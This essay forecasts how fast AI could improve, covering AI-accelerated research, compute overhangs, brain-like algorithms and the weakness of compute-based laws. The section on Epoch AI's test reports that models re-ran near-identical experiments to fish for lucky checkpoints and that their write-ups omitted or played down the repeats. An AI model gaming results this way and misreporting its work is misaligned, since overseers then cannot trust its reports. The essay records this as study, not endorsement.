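In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) of the research organisation Forethought tried to estimate how far software could improve before it reached a limit. They started from the efficiency of human learning, since the brain proves that this level is possible, and then added an allowance for software to surpass it.

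One of the two authors explained in a later discussion of the paper that this allowance is mostly guesswork. The author had interviewed people about ways to improve on the brain and how much each might help, then had others review the results. One reviewer pointed out that there might be other fundamental improvements nobody had listed, so the author included these too, to avoid underestimating the gains. The author also conceded that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range used in the paper's simulations, and that a wider range would make very large gains more likely.

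Where the limit lies also affects how long it takes to reach the brain's level, because progress usually slows near a limit. If the brain is close to the best that any learner can do, the last tenfold improvement may be much harder than the first, which would make the table's figures too low. If the limit is far beyond the brain, progress need not slow at the brain's level for that reason. If it continued at threefold a year, each further thousandfold gain would take 6.3 years.

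### When AI speeds up the research

All the calculations so far use a past rate of progress, which AI may be changing. METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining research at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data, staffing figures and about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

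Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If growth in compute stays the same, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. (If the two had contributed equally before, methods would have to improve three times as fast.) Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, she uses a factor of two to three.
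2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also compute for experiments. She assumes that the two are about equally important, so the pace grows with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the pace without extra compute therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
3. A faster pace uses up the easy improvements sooner, so sustaining it takes more labour still. She guesses that the figure today is about ten.

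Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Cotra compares it to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside.

The factor of two to three matters most for the extrapolation because it would turn a threefold annual gain into a 9- to 27-fold one, closing the 100-fold gap in 1.4 to 2.1 years instead of 4.2. Cotra also expects the effect to compound, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. In her naive extrapolation, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives within a year.

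Even much weaker compounding would change the table. Suppose the gain is 3-fold in the first year and each later year's gain is the square of the previous one, so the next three are 9-fold, 81-fold and 6,561-fold. The 100-fold gap then closes in 2.3 years and the 10,000-fold gap in 3.2. The hundredfold difference between the two estimates of the brain's efficiency therefore adds less than a year, compared with more than four years at a steady rate.

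Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for the acceleration. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to maintain that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, though somebody who looked only at public models could see it that way. Benchmark scores can also rise without models learning more from each example.

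Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. They are part of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They have moved their forecasts earlier, and all of them now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather have its research done by AIs alone than by the best human researchers without AI.

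### Can the models invent a better method?

Epoch AI tested an ability closer to inventing a new learning algorithm. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to devise a new method for the training that follows pretraining. The method had to beat a strong existing one, and the models had no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

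Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training so much that the figure fell to 15% when corrected for time. Sol's method also seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until a run scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups left out or played down the repeats, so a person has to check everything.

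Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. However, this was a single task, and they say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

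Other tests had similar results, with signs of improvement. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents do AI research without internet access. None of their runs produced a fundamentally new method, although some models chose and ran experiments much better than others. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their speedup by shortening training from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable went beyond such adjustments, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*.

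None of this contradicts Cotra's argument. People can supply the ideas while AI writes the code, runs the experiments and sorts the results, and that may be enough to double the pace of a large research group. AI is likely to help most where a computer can score each attempt, as with the FLOP needed to reach a given loss. The amount of text needed to reach that loss is just as easy to score, so AI could also speed up work on the data gap if developers chose to aim at it. But if matching the brain depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has thought of, the result on inventing methods matters more than the overall speedup, and one weak result from mid-2026 models is too little evidence to predict when AI will invent such an algorithm.

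## What would happen if machines suddenly learned as efficiently as people?

Forecasts based on past progress assume that efficiency improves by some factor each year. If Byrnes is right that the brain runs a much better algorithm that nobody has found, most of the improvement could come in a single step. By then developers would own an enormous amount of hardware, bought for algorithms that need far more computation.

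If machines suddenly learned as efficiently as people, the result would be a compute overhang, which LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Suppose a data centre performs 10^26 FLOP in four months, enough to train one leading model. If a new algorithm can produce an equally capable model with 10^24 FLOP, the same data centre can train it in just over a day.

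AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* applies the idea to running the systems. If the hardware to run many powerful systems exists before the software does, many such systems will probably appear soon after the first. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* distinguishes overhangs before and after the invention of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with a person's range of abilities). The first kind arises if somebody finds a good enough algorithm while training runs are still smaller than developers could make them.

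Some people have used the idea of a hardware overhang to argue for building AGI early. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2023 that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff, because less hardware would be available when the algorithm was found. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues that if one gaming computer is enough for AGI, the overhang already exists and hurrying can't prevent it.

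An overhang requires an algorithm that saves computation. A machine that needed 10^28 FLOP to learn English from a three-year-old's 20 million words would be very useful where data is scarce, but few companies could afford to train it. The calculations below assume a machine that needs only as much data and as many operations as a person does.

### A lifetime of learning on existing chips

Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers often use as a unit of AI hardware, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at full speed. If training keeps 10,000 of them 40% busy, a brain's lifetime compute takes:

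10^24 / (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

A single chip would take about 79 years. Either way, the total is roughly 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 million to rent at $2 per chip-hour.

Ten thousand chips is no longer a large number. According to Epoch AI, the largest single data centre in June 2025 had the computing power of 300,000 H100s, and the computing power of the largest site has doubled about every seven months. The 2025 site could perform 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 hours. The machine that needed 10^28 FLOP would use the whole site for more than two and a half years.

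After training, the 10,000 chips could run 4,000 copies of the system, each at the brain's rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. The number of copies that could run worldwide depends on the number of chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was operating at the end of 2025.

A later figure is higher but less certain. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI's July estimate that just over 60 very large data centres had the equivalent of 12 million H100s, about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of 44 million H100 equivalents, but some of those data centres were still under construction. As a check, Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year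 since 2024. If the operating stock grew at the same rate, it would have reached about 27 million by the end of July.

| Brain's FLOP/s | Copies on 16 million H100s | Copies on 44 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 640 million | 1.8 billion |
| 10^15 | 6.4 million | 18 million |
| 10^17 | 64,000 | 180,000 |

Copies can run around the clock, so 18 million of them would work as many hours as about 75 million people working 40-hour weeks. No single company could run that many. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for 1.6 million copies.

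These numbers also assume that FLOP/s is what limits a running system, which is only roughly true. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

### A brain in a box in a basement

In 2025, Byrnes described a much more extreme overhang under the old phrase "brain in a box in a basement". His scenario goes roughly like this:

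1. Language models keep improving but never learn to do things like founding and running a billion-dollar company without human help.
2. A few researchers work on a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex. They test it on toy problems and publish the results. Few people take notice, because language models are far more useful.
3. The new algorithm starts to do impressive things. Getting from there to superintelligence takes perhaps 30 person-years of research at most, and two years or less on the calendar.
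4. Superintelligence arrives while the developers are still testing, in a world that looks much like today's.

The scenario *AI 2027* assumes that the third step takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes expects it to take very little, because a brain-like system would not start by imitating people. Language models gain a great deal of ability early on by copying human text, but he thinks human knowledge then limits them. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch, as AlphaZero did with board games. He expects this to be most of the difficulty, and he thinks an algorithm able to reach human level would go well beyond that level with more training and a little more research.

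He guessed that this was 5 to 25 years away and that training would take a thousandth of the computation used for the leading language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s at 40% use would need about two months for it. Byrnes expects a couple of weeks on hardware of about that size, which is reasonably close for such rough guesses.

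### What one gaming card would require

Byrnes also thinks a single gaming card could be enough, even for training. His example is Nvidia's RTX 4090, which performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The table assumes that the card runs at 40% utilization and that growing up takes 10^9 seconds of brain activity.

| Computation needed to match the brain (FLOP/s) | Thinking speed on one card | Training time on one card |
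|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 33 times human speed | 1 year |
| 10^13 | 3 times human speed | 10 years |
| 10^14 | a third of human speed | 96 years |
| 10^15 | a thirtieth of human speed | 960 years |

This card could therefore run a human-level system at human speed only if matching the brain takes about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s or less, in the lower part of Carlsmith's plausible range. It could train one in a year only if matching the brain takes about 10^12 FLOP/s or less, a tenth of the bottom of that range.

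Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method. He thinks 10^13 to 10^14 signals pass through the brain's synapses each second, and allows one FLOP for each, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOPs per signal. Byrnes allows fewer partly because a study suggests that the branches of some neurons mostly do simple logic, such as responding only when two inputs arrive together. He then feels comfortable removing "like maybe a factor of 100", because engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could program it directly instead of simulating neurons.

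He illustrates this with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3 megahertz processor. A programmer who tried to reproduce the console's behaviour exactly struggled to make the games run at full speed on a 3 gigahertz PC. Less exact programs had run the same games in the 1990s on 25 megahertz PCs.

Removing a factor of 100 would leave 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, which is low enough to train a system on one card. But Byrnes says he gives this factor without justification. The Nintendo example shows that exact simulation can be very wasteful, but the engineers knew what the console was supposed to do, and nobody knows how much of the brain's activity could be left out in the same way. His case for running a system on a gaming card is therefore stronger than his case for training one there. He gave a 75% probability that an RTX 4090 could run a system as capable as the mathematician John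 von Neumann at human speed, after engineers had spent a few years improving the software.

Memory is another problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, equivalent to keeping 100 bits every second for 25 years. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books, Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024, while an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. He did not change his probabilities, but he noted that learning takes more memory than storing the finished knowledge, perhaps because a learner has to keep track of many ideas that turn out to be false, and this makes training on one card even harder.

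### Cannell's thousand GPUs

Jacob Cannell, who also writes on LessWrong, agrees with Byrnes that what's missing is knowledge of the algorithm, but he expects the algorithm to need more hardware than Byrnes does. In 2022, he estimated that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized network in about a month on about 1,000 GPUs (the type of chip that includes both the H100 and gaming cards), at a cost of about $1 million.

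He arrives at 1,000 because of memory. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses takes up one byte, the network fills 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the network takes 1,250 of them, however few operations it performs.

GPUs are also slow to fetch data from memory. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Cannell says that a 2022 GPU could perform about 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. To keep the chip busy, a program has to use each parameter many times each time it fetches it. Cannell's solution is to run about 1,000 copies of the same mind at once with the same parameters. The 1,000 GPUs would then run 1,000 copies at about human speed, but couldn't run one copy a thousand times faster. In a month, the copies would together gain 83 years of experience.

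Byrnes thinks the brain's information could be compressed enough to make most of this memory unnecessary. He understands Cannell to object that compressed memory takes more computation to use. Byrnes responds with the example of GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. He estimates that it uses a tenth as much computation to process one token as the relevant part of the cortex uses for one thought. At six operations per parameter, the figure is closer to a third. The comparison is loose because a token from GPT-3 may accomplish much less than a human thought.

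A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepts 10^14 signals a second as the better estimate but points out that the signals are sparse, meaning that only a small share of synapses is active at any moment. GPUs are fast at multiplying large, full blocks of numbers but much slower at picking out scattered ones. A program that copied the brain's sparse activity might therefore get far less than 40% of a GPU's speed.

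### Whether saving data would save computation

The June 2026 LessWrong essay on the sample efficiency gap gives a different reason to doubt the basement scenario. It reviews the likely causes of the gap, including prior knowledge, learned world models, network size and ways of reusing data, and concludes that most remedies take more computation. Experiments on small collections of text support this. The method in *q0* trained on a twelfth of the text but used about 100 times the computation. The essay estimates that training an AGI would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer GPU can provide. A finished system might still fit on such a GPU, but the essay argues that it probably could not make itself much more capable there, because lasting learning would take too much computation.

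Byrnes, whose low estimate rests mainly on the brain's own computation, accepts in his reply that a brain could in principle resemble an enormous language model. Its size would then explain both why it learns from so little data and why nobody has built AGI yet. He rejects that account because brains, unlike language models, keep learning throughout life and plan with a model of the world, and because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

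The essay's argument gives good reason to doubt that learning from much less data must also take much less computation. The argument is weaker when applied to unknown algorithms, because a survey of known methods can't show how much computation an unknown one would need. The brain is evidence that a physical system can learn this much with limited resources, though it is uncertain how many FLOP that corresponds to.

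The essay's minimum, "a thousand times beyond a gaming card", is also compatible with a machine that learns as efficiently as a brain. A gaming card running for a year at 40% use performs about 10^21 FLOP, and a thousand times that is 10^24, the central estimate of the brain's lifetime compute. The minimum would clearly conflict with brain-level efficiency only if the brain's rate were well below Carlsmith's central figure. Many organisations could still perform that much computation, since about 300 H100s would take just over three months.

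### Experience that has to come in order

To fit thirty years of experience into 2.9 days, the 10,000 chips would have to run one mind at about 4,000 times human speed or combine what thousands of copies learn.

Running one mind that fast may be impossible on hardware like today's. A brain-like network spread over many chips would have to send signals between them, which is slow. *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* cites a comparison in which the supercomputers of 2015 could not quite carry a brain's signals in real time, but Byrnes thinks the comparison is too pessimistic. If 400 chips each handled a cube of brain tissue 13.5 millimetres wide, most connections would stay within one chip, and he estimates that traffic between chips would fall about a thousandfold. As an example of what might be feasible, he scales up AlphaStar's 14-day training run to 10^24 FLOP and gets 140 days,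 or about 80 seconds of experience per second.

Faster chips can't speed up some kinds of experience. A system learning to run a restaurant has to wait for customers, and one learning to grow wheat has to wait for the harvest. Byrnes expects developers to avoid most of this waiting by using books, videos and virtual worlds, with a little real-world practice at the end. That seems reasonable for general knowledge, but less so for skills that nobody can simulate well and that take months to show results.

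### Can copies combine what they learn?

Running many copies at normal speed avoids having to run one mind very fast, but only if the copies can pool their knowledge. In the comments on *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes imagines ten copies of a model like an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a baking programme, a third builds a virtual sandcastle, and so on. Can anyone then produce a single model that knows everything the ten have learned, and is as good as if it had done all ten things in turn?

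His original article had assumed the worst case, that a brain's learning algorithm does not allow this. A commenter objected that animals provide no evidence either way, because they couldn't copy or merge themselves even if their algorithms permitted it. Machine learning systems routinely combine experience gathered in parallel. Thousands of copies of a game-playing agent can play at once, and the training program averages the updates calculated from their games.

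The commenter also described an image classifier that researchers had trained in two ways in 2021. Training took 117,000 steps when each step used a small batch of images and only 3,000 when each step used all of them, so with unlimited hardware the second method could finish 39 times sooner. But it went through the images 3,000 times instead of 300, which took ten times as much computation. Learning in parallel can therefore save time while using more computation, which would reduce the overhang.

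Byrnes agreed that having copies learn in parallel would help, but some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra. He didn't know whether parallel copies would reduce thirty years of learning to fifteen, five or two. If it were two, how long those two years of learning took would still depend on how fast one copy can run.

How often the copies combine their knowledge also matters. If 4,000 newborn copies live separately for three days and then merge, most will have learned the same few things about light, sound and movement, and the merged copy will know far less than an adult. They would have to merge continually so that each could build on what the others had just learned. Gradient descent makes this possible for today's networks, but nobody can test whether it would work for a brain-like algorithm because no such algorithm exists yet.

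### Memory for copies that learn separately

After training, merging also affects how many useful copies can run. Copies that share one set of parameters need little extra memory, but copies that keep learning from different jobs each need memory for their own parameters, unless developers can merge them or store only the differences. At Cannell's figure of 100 terabytes per brain, 16 million H100s have enough memory for about 13,000 separate minds, far fewer than the 6.4 million that their speed would allow. At Byrnes's limit of 100 gigabytes, they would have enough memory for 13 million, so speed would again determine how many could run.

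### Gradual discovery

The jump would be smaller if the algorithm were developed in stages. An early version might learn ten times as efficiently as today's models, and a later one ten times as efficiently as that. Developers would use each version as it came, and competitors and governments would have time to react. The paper that introduced the transformer, for example, appeared in 2017, six years before GPT-4.

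In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes estimated that getting from the first crude code for a brain-like algorithm to well-tested industrial systems would take three to six years. He started from the seven years deep learning took to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, and shortened that because chips, money and trained engineers are now in place. His later estimate of two years or less starts only when the algorithm begins to look impressive, so some of the three to six years could pass while few people were paying attention.

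He argues that anyone who expects a slow transition has to say what would keep slowing it down. More chips, faster chips and more copies would all be available immediately, so they can't be the obstacle. One candidate is slow feedback from the real world. Another is that the brain may rely on hundreds of separate inborn mechanisms, each of which engineers would have to work out. Byrnes expects the existing neuroscience literature to help with such details once the main principle is clear. Marblestone's proposal about reward functions, however, suggests that the details may be a large part of why people learn quickly.

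The effects would also depend on who makes the discovery. Byrnes thinks it could easily be a small group, since researchers tinker far more on small clusters than on the largest ones. In 2025 he cited the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that a valuable idea can stay undiscovered for a long time. He expects language models to be no more than ordinary research tools in the search for the new algorithm, and the models that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method did poorly. If AI does find the algorithm, it will probably do so inside a company that already has hundreds of thousands of chips. The company could then start using it with little delay, but fewer people would have it at first.

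### Laws that count training operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both laws use training computation as a stand-in for ability because developers know it in advance and can measure it easily.

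The stand-in would fail if an algorithm reached human-level ability with a brain's lifetime compute:

| Computation needed to match the brain (FLOP/s) | Training FLOP | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with California's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (training on one gaming card in a year) | 10^21 | 1/10,000 | 1/100,000 |
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
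| 10^17 | 10^26 | 10 times | equal |

Such a system would pass the EU threshold only at the top of Carlsmith's range, and even there it would barely reach California's. Ordinary progress is already weakening the link between computation and ability. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, although some of them set performance records.

Lowering the compute thresholds would not help much. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^23 would cover many old or weak models and still miss a system trained with 10^22. A single threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones only while developers use similarly efficient methods.

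Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users, and can change the threshold as algorithms improve. California requires a yearly review of its definitions. But these provisions work only after somebody has noticed the model. The AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, and Byrnes expects developers to reach superintelligence before they release anything. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would exclude a small research group.

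Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train such a system, so he thinks knowing what every large data centre was doing would help governments only slightly. The LessWrong essay concludes that better algorithms are unlikely to make rules based on computation irrelevant. But its estimate gives little reassurance about the present thresholds, because training could take a thousand times more computation than a gaming card can manage and still reach only a tenth of the EU limit.

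Rules about the compute used to run AI systems would still have some effect. At the central estimate, a million copies working at human speed would need 2.5 million H100s, which is too many to hide. Governments could therefore limit how many copies a company runs, even if they couldn't control who trains one. Byrnes doubts this would be enough, because one or a few systems as capable as von Neumann might be able to design and release a new pandemic virus. Large companies with many more copies could in principle build defences, but he thinks they might fail to coordinate, or never try.
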